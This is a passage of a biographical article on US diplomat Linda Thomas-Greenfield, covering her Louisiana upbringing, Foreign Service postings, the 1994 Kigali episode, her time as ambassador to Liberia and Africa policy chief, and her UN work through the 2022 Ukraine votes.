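# Linda Thomas-Greenfield: Foreign Service Officer and US Ambassador to the United Nations

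## Education and early Foreign Service career, 1970 to 2008

Linda Thomas-Greenfield (born 22 November 1952) is an American diplomat who was US Ambassador to the United Nations from February 2021 to January 2025. Before that she spent 35 years in the US Foreign Service, the corps of career diplomats who rotate between embassies abroad and the State Department in Washington. She joined in 1982 and worked mainly on Africa and on refugees, with postings in Jamaica, Nigeria, The Gambia, Kenya, Pakistan and Switzerland. She was ambassador to Liberia from 2008 to 2012, then Director General of the Foreign Service from 2012 to 2013, in charge of recruiting, assigning and promoting its staff. From 2013 to 2017 she was Assistant Secretary of State for African Affairs, running US policy towards sub-Saharan Africa. She retired in 2017. According to *The People's Ambassador*, an interview the American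 Foreign Service Association published after giving her its lifetime award in October 2025, she had by then worked for six presidents of both parties.

### The Foreign Service and the United Nations

Most Foreign Service officers enter by competitive examination. They change jobs every few years and compete with colleagues of the same rank for promotion, and those who go too long without a promotion have to leave. New entrants cannot be choosy about the work. As Thomas-Greenfield said in the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's *Amb. Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2019), "we all have to be generalists".

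The president, by contrast, chooses political appointees, who may be campaign advisers, donors or former politicians and usually leave when that president does. The distinction is less clear in senior posts because the president nominates, and the Senate confirms, all ambassadors and assistant secretaries, including those from the career service. Thomas-Greenfield held all her posts up to 2017 as a career officer. She had retired and then advised Joe Biden's 2020 campaign before she went to the UN, so that last job was a political appointment.

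The ambassador who heads a country's mission at UN headquarters is called its Permanent Representative and works mainly with the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council has 15 member states and can make binding decisions on peace and security, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the member holding it chooses some of the topics it discusses. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and resolutions on world affairs are recommendations.

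When Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its partners went to the General Assembly and won 141 votes for a condemnation that Russia was free to ignore. In Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield on Ethics, Diplomacy, & Public Service* (2022), Thomas-Greenfield said that if the resolution had condemned the United States, "we would probably veto it as well". The Security Council also has no troops of its own to send against a government or a militia. When the interviewer in KALW's *Linda Thomas-Greenfield discusses U.S. diplomacy and her foreign service career* (2024) asked why the Council had not stopped the war in Sudan, she said it "is not a war machine".

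### Louisiana, Wisconsin and Liberia

Thomas-Greenfield, the eldest of eight children, grew up in Baker, a small town outside Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Several profiles give Baker as her birthplace, but she told a Carnegie Council audience that her father had to drive her mother 90 miles to Charity Hospital in New Orleans, the only hospital that would see Black women. Her father could not read or write, and her mother had an eighth-grade education, according to Lynch and Gramer's (2021) *Foreign Policy* profile, *Gumbo Diplomacy Comes to Turtle Bay*.

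Baker High, the school down the road from Thomas-Greenfield's house, admitted only white pupils. She went to Northwestern High School, an all-Black school for first through twelfth grade, about 10 or 15 miles away in Zachary. Baker High integrated in 1968, but she and most of the other Black pupils stayed at Northwestern. In 1970 she became the first in her family to finish high school.

Her first contact with Africa came in eighth grade, when the Peace Corps used a closed Black college in the town to train volunteers for Somalia and Swaziland. The trainers invited local children to join the language classes, and she took siSwati. According to the Chicago Maroon, she also remembered that African members of the group insisted on using a laundry with a "for whites only" sign on its door.

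Thomas-Greenfield entered Louisiana State University (LSU) in the summer of 1970. The university had only recently begun admitting Black students, under a court order. David Duke, later a Ku Klux Klan leader, was a student there and made speeches on campus. In LSU's *Overcoming Adversity with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, U.S. Ambassador to UN* (2022), she told the university's president that those years were "not a period of fun and happiness". The university put her on academic probation after her first semester. She earned her bachelor's degree in 1974.

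Leo Hamilton, a college friend, told Lynch and Gramer that Thomas-Greenfield was already talking about the Foreign Service as a student. But she recalls thinking of teaching or the law, because she knew teachers and knew of one lawyer, and says diplomacy did not occur to her until she had lived abroad. She planned to earn a master's degree at the University of Wisconsin and then come home to attend LSU's law school. The trip to Madison in 1974 was her first flight and her first time outside Louisiana.

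Published accounts disagree about the field and year of that master's degree. AllGov, a website that profiles US officials, lists political science in 1976. The university's *Honorary doctorate recognizes career in international diplomacy* gives public administration in 1975, which matches what Thomas-Greenfield and AFSA say. The Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Linda Thomas-Greenfield MA’75* also gives 1975 but lists the field as political science. The year 1975 is therefore safe, and public administration is the better-supported field. The confusion probably arose because she stayed on for a doctorate in political science.

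Crawford Young, a scholar of African politics whose class met at 7:30 a.m., had changed Thomas-Greenfield's plans. She passed her preliminary examinations and won a fellowship for fieldwork in Liberia, according to UW–Madison's *UW Alumna Linda Thomas-Greenfield confirmed as Ambassador to the United Nations*. She went in 1978 at Young's urging, as she recalled in her *University of Wisconsin-Madison Commencement Address* (2022), and stayed for a little over a year. Her research was on rice and politics. While she was there, in April 1979, a proposed rise in the price of rice set off deadly riots in Monrovia. She left the country later that year.

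In Monrovia she met American diplomats, including her future husband, Lafayette Greenfield, who worked at the embassy. She first took the Foreign Service examination there, according to Conti's profile for the Meridian Center for Global Leadership, *Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield*. Finnegan (2020) reports in *Veteran diplomat Linda Thomas-Greenfield returns as Biden's pick for UN envoy* that she passed in 1980 but turned the job down and taught political science at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania while working on her dissertation. Two years later she changed her mind, gave up the doctorate and joined the Foreign Service.

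### First postings, 1982 to 1994

When Thomas-Greenfield joined the Foreign Service, women officers were suing the State Department in *Palmer*, and Black members of the Foreign Service were suing it in *Thomas*, whose plaintiff, Walter Thomas, was not related to her. "I truly felt isolated," she told AFSA, and she described the first couple of years as extraordinarily difficult.

Her first post, in 1982, was as a consular officer in Kingston, Jamaica. Burkina Faso had been her first choice, but her new husband was working in Washington and Kingston was an easier commute. Consular officers handle visas and help their country's citizens abroad. Early in her career she visited Americans in foreign jails to check that the authorities were respecting their rights, and helped families bring home the bodies of relatives who had died overseas.

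In those years she also considered resigning over President Reagan's White House meeting with Samuel Doe, who had taken power in Liberia in a bloody coup in 1980. Thomas-Greenfield, who knew the country, thought the meeting was wrong and said so to a more senior officer. He told her that nobody would notice if she quit, and that she should stay until she held a position in which people would listen to her. She has passed the same advice on to younger diplomats. It fairly reflects a career officer's position, since the president decides whom to meet and the officer serves that policy or leaves.

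She then spent two and a half years in Nigeria, where she was working in the political section of the embassy in Lagos in about 1986. She spent the next three years in The Gambia. From 1991 to 1993 she worked in Washington as a staff assistant in the office of the Director General, which she would run two decades later.

By April 1994 she was in Nairobi, Kenya, as the State Department's regional refugee officer. Nine months into the posting, according to AllGov, she told a *Washington Post* reporter that burglars had broken into her house five times despite an electric fence. The local police then stationed two officers on the grounds, but the officers began asking her for money, and she paid because she had become "more afraid not to".

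### Kigali, April 1994

Her job in Nairobi took her to Rwanda on 5 April 1994. The year before, the Rwandan government had signed a peace accord with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement led by members of the Tutsi minority, and Tutsi refugees were expected to return from neighbouring countries. She was there to look at plans for their return and the situation of refugees who had recently arrived from Burundi. She stayed with Joyce Leader, the second-in-command at the US embassy and a friend from Lagos. Some profiles, including Conti's, describe Thomas-Greenfield as posted to the Kigali embassy, but Leader (2020) makes clear in *From Hope to Horror* that Thomas-Greenfield was visiting.

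The two women spent 6 April meeting officials. An RPF representative told them that many refugees had already crossed back from Uganda on their own. At about 8:30 that evening, they were having dinner with staff of the UN refugee agency when they heard an explosion. Half an hour later, the US ambassador telephoned to say that a plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana had crashed. Someone had shot it down, killing everyone on board.

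Gunfire close to the house woke them at five the next morning. At 8:15 Leader's next-door neighbour, Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana, rang to ask whether she could climb over the garden wall to safety, and Leader agreed. When a UN peacekeeper's blue beret appeared above the wall, somebody outside the gate opened fire, and Leader called off the attempt. About an hour later, around fourteen soldiers of the presidential guard came to search the house for the prime minister. Several of them confronted Thomas-Greenfield, a tall Black woman, and insisted in French that she was a Tutsi. She did not know French but understood the accusation. She waved her passport while Leader repeated that her guest was an American diplomat from Nairobi, and after much shouting the soldiers accepted this.

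Thomas-Greenfield then sat in the front hall holding Leader's puppy on a short leash while the soldiers searched for more than an hour. They found the gardener, a Tutsi named Jonathan, hiding in the pantry and beat him. Half an hour after the soldiers left, the women heard a volley of shots, a scream and men cheering, and knew that the prime minister was dead. Over the next hundred days, the killers murdered some 800,000 Tutsi and moderate Hutu.

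Thomas-Greenfield gave a more personal account in a 2018 TED talk, quoted by Lynch and Gramer, in which she said that "a glazed-eyed young man" with orders to kill a woman named Agathe mistook her for Agathe. She told a Carnegie Council audience in 2022 that, with his gun at her head, she smiled and said her name was Linda so that he would at least know whom he was killing. She said he then told her his name, lowered the gun, and talked with her.

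Leader does not mention this exchange. In her account, the soldiers called Thomas-Greenfield, her guest, a Tutsi, but the prime minister was a Hutu. Leader thought it lucky that they had come too early to be drunk or on drugs. Both women gave their accounts from memory years later, and the accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because there were many soldiers in the house and Leader spent part of the search arguing with those in the kitchen. But both accounts mention the passport, which is the simpler explanation for why the soldiers let Thomas-Greenfield go. Thomas-Greenfield does not insist on her own explanation. In 2022 she said, "I don't know if that's what saved my life, but I decided it did."

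AllGov wrongly reports that Thomas-Greenfield watched the soldiers kill the gardener. In Leader's account, he survived and spent that night with the two women and the puppy in a windowless hallway about eight feet by ten. During the day, while Leader made phone calls, Thomas-Greenfield had defrosted and cooked two turkeys from the freezer in case they had to leave in a hurry.

Documents at the National Security Archive show that by 8 April the US government had decided to withdraw all Americans, who left by road for Burundi. The embassy's Rwandan employees stayed behind. Conti reports that Thomas-Greenfield wrote each of them a personal letter in her last moments at the embassy, hoping it would help them get out of the country.

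Thomas-Greenfield has publicly drawn a lesson about kindness from her encounter with a gunman in Kigali. She credits her mother with teaching her kindness, calls it the best weapon a diplomat has, and brought that belief to the UN. One encounter is weak evidence that kindness works on gunmen. She has also told the story when arguing for a more diverse Foreign Service.

### Refugee work, 1996 to 2008

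Thomas-Greenfield moved to Pakistan in August 1996 as refugee coordinator, with instructions to wind down the Afghan refugee camps and support people returning home. Her job changed when the Taliban took Kabul weeks later. The United States was the largest funder of the aid agencies working inside Afghanistan, so she travelled there to assess their work and argued with Taliban officials about women's rights and girls' schooling.

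By her account, on one of those trips she met the Taliban's health minister, who had barred women from working in hospitals even though female patients could not see male doctors. When he accused her of imposing her culture on him, she took off her veil, said she had worn it out of respect, and asked whether he meant that a sick woman, such as his own mother, could only die. The aid workers present were furious with her. The next day he let women return to work if a male relative came with them, even a two-year-old son. She learned that the minister's mother was seriously ill, that he had been asking an agency to fly her to Pakistan, and that he had assumed Thomas-Greenfield knew. Her word is the only source for the story, and the concession may have owed as much to a lucky guess as to persuasion.

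After Pakistan, she worked in Geneva at the US mission to the UN agencies based there, including the refugee agency. This was her first job inside the UN system. In 2000 she received the Warren Christopher Award for Outstanding Achievement in Global Affairs, according to BlackPast.

In July 2001 she published a five-page article, "US refugee admissions history and policy", in the journal *Refugee Survey Quarterly*. It dealt with a system in which the president, after consulting Congress, set the number of refugees the country would admit before each fiscal year and divided it among regions of the world. Immigration officers then decided individual cases. According to the Office of Refugee Resettlement's *Annual ORR Reports to Congress*, an applicant had to meet the definition of a refugee in the Refugee Act of 1980, be admissible under US law, have no permanent home in another country, and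 be of "special humanitarian concern" to the United States. This last requirement generally meant having relatives in the country or a past tie to it through work or study.

Two months after the article appeared, the attacks of 11 September halted refugee admissions. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that President Bush did not sign the annual decision on admissions until 21 November, and that no refugee could enter after 1 October without it. Arrivals resumed in the week of 10 December, under tighter security checks.

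From 2004 to 2006 Thomas-Greenfield helped run the State Department's side of this work as deputy assistant secretary in the Bureau of Population, Refugees, and Migration, which manages refugee admissions and pays for aid to refugees abroad. The president kept the power to set admission numbers. It was her fifth refugee job, and she told AFSA that before each one colleagues had warned her that she would not get promoted and that her career would be finished, but they were wrong in her case. In the same interview she called the current administration's plan to admit 7,500 refugees in fiscal year 2026 "extraordinarily disappointing" and gave a figure of up to 120,000 a year for earlier times.

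In 2005 Thomas-Greenfield led the State Department's observers at the Liberian election that made Ellen Johnson Sirleaf president. From 2006 to 2008 she was principal deputy assistant secretary for African affairs, the senior deputy to the official who runs Africa policy. In 2007 she put herself forward to be ambassador to The Gambia, but the assistant secretary thought she should aim higher and suggested Kenya. According to Finnegan, she replied that if she was good enough for Kenya, she wanted Liberia. She returned to Liberia as ambassador in August 2008.

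## Liberia, State Department personnel and Africa policy, 2008 to 2020

### Ambassador to Liberia, 2008 to 2012

When Thomas-Greenfield presented her credentials in Monrovia on 27 August 2008, Liberia had been at peace for five years. Its two civil wars, from 1989 to 1997 and from 1999 to 2003, had ruined the economy and most of the state. The Congressional Research Service report *Liberia’s Post-War Development* (May 2010) put national income at $170 per person and life expectancy at about 42 years. Nearly 10,000 UN soldiers and police were still in the country, and many Liberians trusted them more than their own police.

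Inspectors spent two weeks at the US embassy in Monrovia in the autumn of 2007. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Embassy Monrovia, Liberia* reports that the staff had doubled in two years and did not have enough offices or housing. Adoption requests had risen sharply, and the inspectors found solid evidence that adoption agencies were submitting falsified documents.

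Thomas-Greenfield recalled to AFSA that Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, had told her to help Liberia's president and people succeed. At her confirmation hearing that May, she said in *Statement of Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2008) that US aid to Liberia averaged about $180 million a year. That was about $50 per Liberian, equivalent to more than a quarter of national income. Congress and the administration set the amount, and her job was to make the agencies spending it work with each other, the Liberian government and other donors.

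Much of the American effort went into building a new army. The State Department had spent about $241 million on it by September 2009, mostly through two contractors, DynCorp International and Pacific Architects and Engineers. They trained about 2,000 soldiers, at roughly $120,000 each, including the cost of rebuilding and running bases. To keep out human rights abusers, the screeners accepted fewer than one applicant in five. They had hoped that a fifth of the force would be women, but the final share was less than 5%.

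Most of the recruiting for Liberia's new army was over within months of Thomas-Greenfield's arrival. Her authority is clearer in the next phase, Operation Onward Liberty, which began in early 2010. About 60 American military personnel, most of them Marines, were to mentor the army for five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, she vetted and authorised their activities while a Marine officer ran the daily work. Officers from Nigeria, Ghana and Benin commanded the army at the time, and the UN did not expect it to operate independently before 2012.

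Thomas-Greenfield already knew President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, and says this won her a warm welcome. During her first year, a local newspaper named her "The People's Ambassador" because she went to markets, schools and the tea shops where unemployed teachers gathered. A school in Margibi County now bears her name.

She had promised the Senate that she would attack corruption publicly and stand with Sirleaf, and it was hard to do both. Auditors then reported millions of dollars in unaccounted-for spending at four ministries, and several ministers lost their jobs over alleged mismanagement or corruption. In February 2010 the internal affairs minister, Sirleaf's brother, resigned over a procurement case. Liberia's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had recommended barring Sirleaf from office for 30 years, apparently because she had briefly supported the warlord Charles Taylor at the start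 of the first war. Sirleaf announced in January 2010 that she would still run again. Washington continued to support her. Hillary Clinton, Rice's successor, praised Sirleaf's leadership in April 2009 and lectured the Liberian legislature on corruption that August, while American aid paid for anti-corruption and financial management programmes.

The election of 2011 was the "major test" that Thomas-Greenfield had told senators to expect. Sirleaf led the first round on 11 October with about 44% of the vote, four days after winning a share of the Nobel Peace Prize. The runner-up, Winston Tubman, alleged fraud and boycotted the run-off. The day before the run-off, police fired on his supporters in Monrovia and killed at least one person. Sirleaf then won about 91% of the vote on a turnout of under 40%. Liberia had avoided a return to war, but a run-off with only one active candidate reflected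 poorly on its democracy.

A better sign came later, when Tubman's running mate, the former footballer George Weah, won the next presidential election and took over from Sirleaf in January 2018, according to Cook's *Liberia* (2018). Thomas-Greenfield had left almost six years earlier, and most of the credit belongs to Liberians. She had remained popular there, though. When she returned as Assistant Secretary to speak at a Monrovia university, students cheered her for saying that she liked beer and had just drunk a local one with lunch, according to the Liberian news site Bush Chicken.

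### Director General of the Foreign Service, 2012 to 2013

She left Monrovia at the end of February 2012 and became Director General in April. She was also Director of Human Resources, which made her responsible for the State Department's civil servants and its embassies' local staff as well as the Foreign Service. She had about 400 employees to manage a workforce of 60,000, according to the chairman's introduction in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Continuing Threat of Boko Haram* (2014), the transcript of a later hearing at which she testified. AFSA and the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's *Ambassador (ret.) Linda Thomas-Greenfield* both put the workforce at 70,000. Most of these workers were local embassy staff, and the Foreign Service had fewer than 15,000 members.

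A Director General has limited control over who rises. Examiners pick the entrants, panels of officers rank their colleagues for promotion, the president chooses the ambassadors, and Congress decides how many salaries to fund. When Thomas-Greenfield discussed the job with AFSA, she talked about visiting local staff and diplomats' families in the field and did not mention hiring figures.

In *The Transformation of Diplomacy*, Burns and Thomas-Greenfield (2020) reported that the top four ranks of the Foreign Service were whiter than they had been two decades earlier, a period that included Thomas-Greenfield's 16 months in charge of personnel. People of colour held only 10% of those top jobs. Black and Hispanic members each made up 7% of the whole service, well below their shares of the US labour force.

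It would be unfair to blame her for much of this. Officers take about 20 years to reach the senior ranks, so the figures mostly reflect whom the department hired in the 1990s and whom it failed to keep. But they also give no reason to credit her with a turnaround. She and Burns admit that they would have put their reform ideas on the "too hard" pile when they were serving.

### Boko Haram, 2013 to 2015

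On 6 August 2013 Thomas-Greenfield took over the Bureau of African Affairs, which handles relations with 49 countries. On 13 November she testified before two House subcommittees about Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in north-eastern Nigeria. Karen Bass, a Democratic member, said the group's attacks had killed nearly 4,000 people since 2010.

For more than a year some members of Congress had wanted the State Department to list Boko Haram as a foreign terrorist organisation. Thomas-Greenfield's predecessor, Johnnie Carson, had resisted, arguing that the group mainly threatened Nigerians. The department finally listed it, along with a splinter group called Ansaru, on the day of the hearing. The Secretary of State decides such listings, and Thomas-Greenfield's part was to announce and defend this one. Christopher Smith, the Republican chairman, had introduced a bill demanding the listing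 and called the listing "historic". Ted Poe, his co-chairman, said it was long overdue. In her testimony she acknowledged that complaint and said the department had taken its time to get the decision right.

A listing helps the Treasury freeze bank accounts and gives American police and prosecutors more powers. When Poe asked how a listing would affect Boko Haram's income, Thomas-Greenfield said the group lived off kidnapping and other crimes and she doubted that it kept its money in legal instruments. She was also frank about how little the department knew. She had asked for the number of fighters while preparing for the hearing, but could say only that it was somewhere between the hundreds and the thousands.

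She argued mainly that Nigeria could not defeat Boko Haram by force alone. She said that corruption and neglect in the north drew young men to the group, and that abuses by the security forces drew more. Some Nigerian units had already lost American training under the Leahy law, which bars US help to foreign units when there is credible evidence that they committed gross human rights violations.

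Smith thought officials were applying that law too broadly and excluding soldiers who might improve with training. Thomas-Greenfield answered that it covered only units with links to abuses, but she did not know whether any units in the north were still eligible. She later confirmed in writing that other Nigerian units were still receiving help.

Emmanuel Ogebe, a Nigerian lawyer who testified after her, made a broader attack on US policy. The Nigerian army had once detained and tortured him, yet he thought Washington was too hard on it. He said a "warped theology" drove the killing, and that blaming poverty and bad government was misleading. He also objected to Thomas-Greenfield's statement that Boko Haram had killed more Muslims than Christians. Two months earlier, he said, gunmen had stopped cars on a highway, checked the passengers' names against their identity cards, and killed 152 Christians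 and about 19 Muslims who carried government cards.

Under questioning from Smith, Thomas-Greenfield had already agreed that Boko Haram focused disproportionately on Christians and targeted them for their faith. This is compatible with her claim about Muslim deaths, since most people in the north-east are Muslim. Neither she nor Ogebe produced a full count. Ogebe's own evidence on motives was mixed. He described some recruits who took as little as $30 to fight and others whom Boko Haram had abducted and forced to join.

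Thomas-Greenfield was least convincing on aid. Smith read out Ogebe's charge that the United States had given the victims nothing. She said American money went through international organisations and so did not carry the American flag, but she gave no figure for Nigeria. She conceded that northerners were not seeing Americans. The department had chosen staff for a consulate in Kano, the north's largest city, but could not send them because of the danger.

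Five months after the hearing, Boko Haram kidnapped more than 200 schoolgirls from the town of Chibok. Thomas-Greenfield's deputy, Jackson, updated the Senate on the American response that May (Jackson, *#BringBackOurGirls*, 2014). In June, Smith used the word "supposedly" about the benefits of the listing he had fought for (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *The Ongoing Struggle Against Boko Haram*, 2014). The kidnapping fits Thomas-Greenfield's modest account of what the listing could do, though it does not prove that the listing was a mistake.

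She had also warned in 2013 that Nigeria's coming election was adding to the tension. She was at a polling centre in Abuja on 28 March 2015 when Nigerians voted out President Goodluck Jonathan, who conceded. He was the first sitting Nigerian president to lose an election.

### Ebola, 2014 to 2015

The West African Ebola epidemic started in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. It killed more than 11,000 people in the three countries, almost 5,000 of them Liberians. In August 2014, soldiers from Liberia's new army, which Americans had trained, fired on a crowd protesting against the quarantine of West Point, a poor district of Monrovia, and a 15-year-old boy died.

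On 16 September 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would send about 3,000 military personnel to West Africa, with a headquarters in Monrovia. They were to build treatment units, train health workers and move supplies. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money to fight Ebola at home and abroad. Most of the troops had left by the end of April 2015, and the World Health Organization first declared Liberia free of the disease on 9 May.

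Critics said the Americans had come late. Cases in Liberia were already falling when most of the treatment units opened, and the *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 units built by the US military had treated 28 Ebola patients in total. Defenders could answer that nobody knew in September 2014 how fast the epidemic would fade, and that having too many beds was better than having too few.

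AFSA credits Thomas-Greenfield with a "critical role" in the Ebola response but does not say what she did. Many others were also involved. Obama decided to send the troops, USAID, the government's development agency, led the civilian work in the region, and Ron Klain coordinated the effort from the White House. Within the State Department, a separate Ebola unit reported to Nancy Powell, Thomas-Greenfield's predecessor as Director General. The Africa bureau would naturally have dealt with the governments of the three affected countries, and probably few American officials knew Liberia's better than Thomas-Greenfield did. She greeted Sirleaf at the State Department on 27 February 2015, when the Liberian president visited Washington as the epidemic was subsiding. But this evidence is not enough to list the Ebola response among her personal achievements.

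### Departure and private work, 2017 to 2020

Thomas-Greenfield left the Africa bureau on 10 March 2017, seven weeks after Donald Trump took office. African ambassadors and business executives had packed her farewell reception three days earlier, according to the Embassy of Liberia's *Farewell Reception for Outgoing Assist. Secretary Thomas-Greenfield* (2017). Her Georgetown University biography says she retired in 2017. In November 2020, the *Los Angeles Times* described her as one of the victims of a purge of senior officials and career professionals.

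Both accounts can be right, because a president can remove an assistant secretary at any time, but a career officer who loses such a post still belongs to the Foreign Service. According to Georgetown's biography, she arrived there that spring as a "Senior State Department Fellow", which suggests that she lost the job first and retired afterwards. She was also 64, and Foreign Service officers normally have to retire at 65 unless they hold a post that needs Senate confirmation. Losing the bureau therefore meant that her Foreign Service career was almost over.

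From autumn 2017 to spring 2019 she was a resident fellow in African studies at Georgetown. She also became a senior vice president at Albright Stonebridge Group, where she ran the Africa practice. The firm, whose co-chairs were former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and former Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez, advises companies on dealing with foreign governments. In 2019 she gave the speech at a Confucius Institute that later complicated her confirmation.

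### *The Transformation of Diplomacy*, 2020

In September 2020, six weeks before the presidential election, *Foreign Affairs* published an article by Thomas-Greenfield and William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state. The two had joined the Foreign Service in the same class of 32 people in January 1982. They argued that good diplomacy depends on investing in people, and that earlier reformers had spent too much effort redrawing the organisation chart.

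They accused Trump of wrecking the State Department by driving out its experts. Nearly a quarter of the senior Foreign Service had left since 2017. Only one of the 28 jobs at assistant secretary level, Thomas-Greenfield's former level, was held by a serving career officer confirmed by the Senate. Only four of 189 ambassadors were Black. They also wrote that 60% of career ambassadors had gone, but that figure represents few people because career ambassador is an honorary top rank that only a handful of officers hold at once.

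Burns and Thomas-Greenfield blamed Trump only in part. They described a department in which a policy paper might need 15 or more sign-offs before it reached the secretary's office, and hiring a diplomat could take two years. A quarter of the officers in jobs that required a foreign language did not speak it well enough. Fear of physical risk had kept diplomats inside fortified embassies, away from the people they were supposed to meet. These problems had built up under presidents of both parties, including those whom Burns and Thomas-Greenfield had served in senior posts.

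They first proposed bringing in experienced people quickly, because new recruits would take decades to fill the gaps. They wanted the department to rehire experts who had been forced out, let civil servants and outsiders join in mid-career, and create a reserve of former officers for short assignments. They also proposed scholarships for students who planned to become diplomats, modelled on the military's officer training programme in universities. Under their plan, the diplomatic corps would resemble the country's population by 2030. Career officers would get at least half of the assistant secretary jobs and three-quarters of the ambassadorships, and a new chief technology officer would report directly to the secretary.

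The proposal to let people enter at mid-career was awkward, because officers who have spent years working their way up have good reason to dislike such competitors. The authors acknowledged that the idea had once seemed heretical to them. They were more realistic about timing. They wrote that a new administration should do what it could in its first year without new laws or much new money, and only then ask Congress to replace the Foreign Service Act of 1980. Without a new law, the next president could undo the reforms as easily as this one had made them.

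Joe Biden won the election in November and put Thomas-Greenfield on the volunteer team reviewing the State Department for the transition. *Biden Team Pledges To Pull State Department Out Of Period Of Crisis* (Kelemen, 2020), an American public radio report on the incoming administration's plans, began with the article.

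## Ambassador to the United Nations, 2021 to 2025

### Confirmation

Biden announced in November 2020 that he would nominate Thomas-Greenfield as ambassador to the UN, with a seat in his cabinet and on the National Security Council. At her confirmation hearing on 27 January 2021, Republican senators asked mostly about China, especially a speech she had given in October 2019 at the Confucius Institute of Savannah State University, a historically Black university in Georgia. The Chinese government funds Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture on foreign campuses, and many in Congress regarded them as propaganda outlets.

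She had said in the speech that both the United States and China could be good for Africa. According to the China Global South Project's *China’s Engagement in Africa Becomes Focal Point at Linda Thomas-Greenfield’s Confirmation Hearing* (2021), Republicans thought this far too kind to China. She explained, according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nomination of Hon. Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2021), that she had accepted the invitation from the university, where she had recruited for the Foreign Service before, and that she wanted to interest its students in diplomatic careers. Marco Rubio asked how someone with 35 years in diplomacy could have missed the warnings about the institutes. She replied that she knew what they did but had been surprised to find this one working in local schools, and she called her association with it "a huge mistake".

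Ted Cruz was not satisfied and held up the committee's vote, as Bade (2021) reported in *Ted Cruz delays vote on Joe Biden's UN nominee Linda Thomas-Greenfield*. When the committee met on 4 February, Cruz said the speech had not contained a single critical word about China and had praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure abroad. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2021) shows that her supporters hardly contested this description. James Risch, the senior Republican, said she herself had acknowledged that the speech was soft on China and ignored its human rights record, but he would not judge her career by one speech. Bob Menendez, the Democratic chairman, pointed out that she had voiced concern about Chinese lending to poor African countries as early as 2007, and that the university had paid her $1,500 fee.

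Cruz was right about the speech, but his criticism of the rest of her record was less convincing. For example, he criticized her for saying she wanted Africans to be able to "strike and negotiate better deals with the Chinese". That was a reasonable aim for an official in charge of Africa policy, and it was unlikely to please Beijing.

The committee approved her 18 to 4, and the full Senate confirmed her 78 to 20 on 23 February. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 117th Congress* (2021) lists 28 Republicans voting for her and 20 against. She presented her credentials in New York two days later.

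### How much an ambassador decides

The US ambassador to the UN votes on instructions from Washington. On a major vote, the State Department and the White House settle the position, and the president can overrule both. The ambassador can argue for a different position beforehand, and Thomas-Greenfield's cabinet rank gave her a better chance of being heard than most ambassadors have. She also had some freedom to choose which countries to lobby, what wording to offer them and how to explain the vote.

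At her confirmation hearing, Senator Ron Johnson asked whether defending Taiwan should include selling it weapons. She guessed that it should but left the matter "to the powers who make those kinds of decisions". Senator Marco Rubio asked whether China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. She called China's actions horrific but said the State Department was reviewing the previous administration's finding of genocide. The new administration kept that finding, and as ambassador she also called the actions genocide.

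Other countries also limited what she could do. She promised Senator Chris Murphy that she would find a way to reopen the border crossings for aid to Syria that the Security Council had closed in 2020. In July 2021 the Council kept the one remaining crossing open, but Russia would not agree to reopen any others.

An ambassador has more freedom to choose topics during the Council presidency, which Thomas-Greenfield held in March 2021, May 2022, August 2023 and December 2024. She made hunger caused by war a main topic of the first three. Secretary of State Antony Blinken came to New York to chair the debates on it in 2022 and 2023. The United States also used its presidencies for meetings on digital technology in May 2022 and on AI in December 2024, nine months after the General Assembly adopted the AI resolution.

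### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day the Security Council voted on a draft by the United States and Albania that demanded an immediate withdrawal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*, eleven members voted for it and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia, which held the Council's presidency that month, vetoed it. Thomas-Greenfield, who had expected the veto, told the Russian ambassador that he could not veto the UN Charter and announced that the matter would go to the General Assembly.

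A 1950 resolution called "Uniting for peace" allows the General Assembly to take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members has blocked the Council. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session, and no veto applies because the request counts as procedural. The Council called a session on 27 February by the same 11 votes to 1. It had last done so in 1982, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

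On 2 March the General Assembly condemned the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Only Belarus, Syria, North Korea and Eritrea voted with Russia, and even Cuba abstained (Lederer and Peltz, 2022, *U.N. Assembly votes to demand that Russia stops the war in Ukraine*). The Russian ambassador complained that Western governments had used open threats to win votes. Thomas-Greenfield said the result showed that Russia was "isolated and alone". A second resolution, on the humanitarian consequences of the invasion, passed on 24 March by 140 votes to 5 with 38 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text Recognizing Scale of Humanitarian Woes*).

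The third vote was harder to win. In early April, after Russian troops left Bucha, near Kyiv, photographs showed the bodies of civilians in the town's streets. Thomas-Greenfield was visiting Ukrainian refugees in Moldova and Romania. At Bucharest's main railway station, she announced that the United States would try to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, a separate UN body of 47 states in Geneva. She called Russia's membership a "farce", according to KPBS's *U.S. ambassador to the U.N. calls for suspending Russia* (2022), and insisted that suspension would be more than symbolic because it would isolate Russia further.

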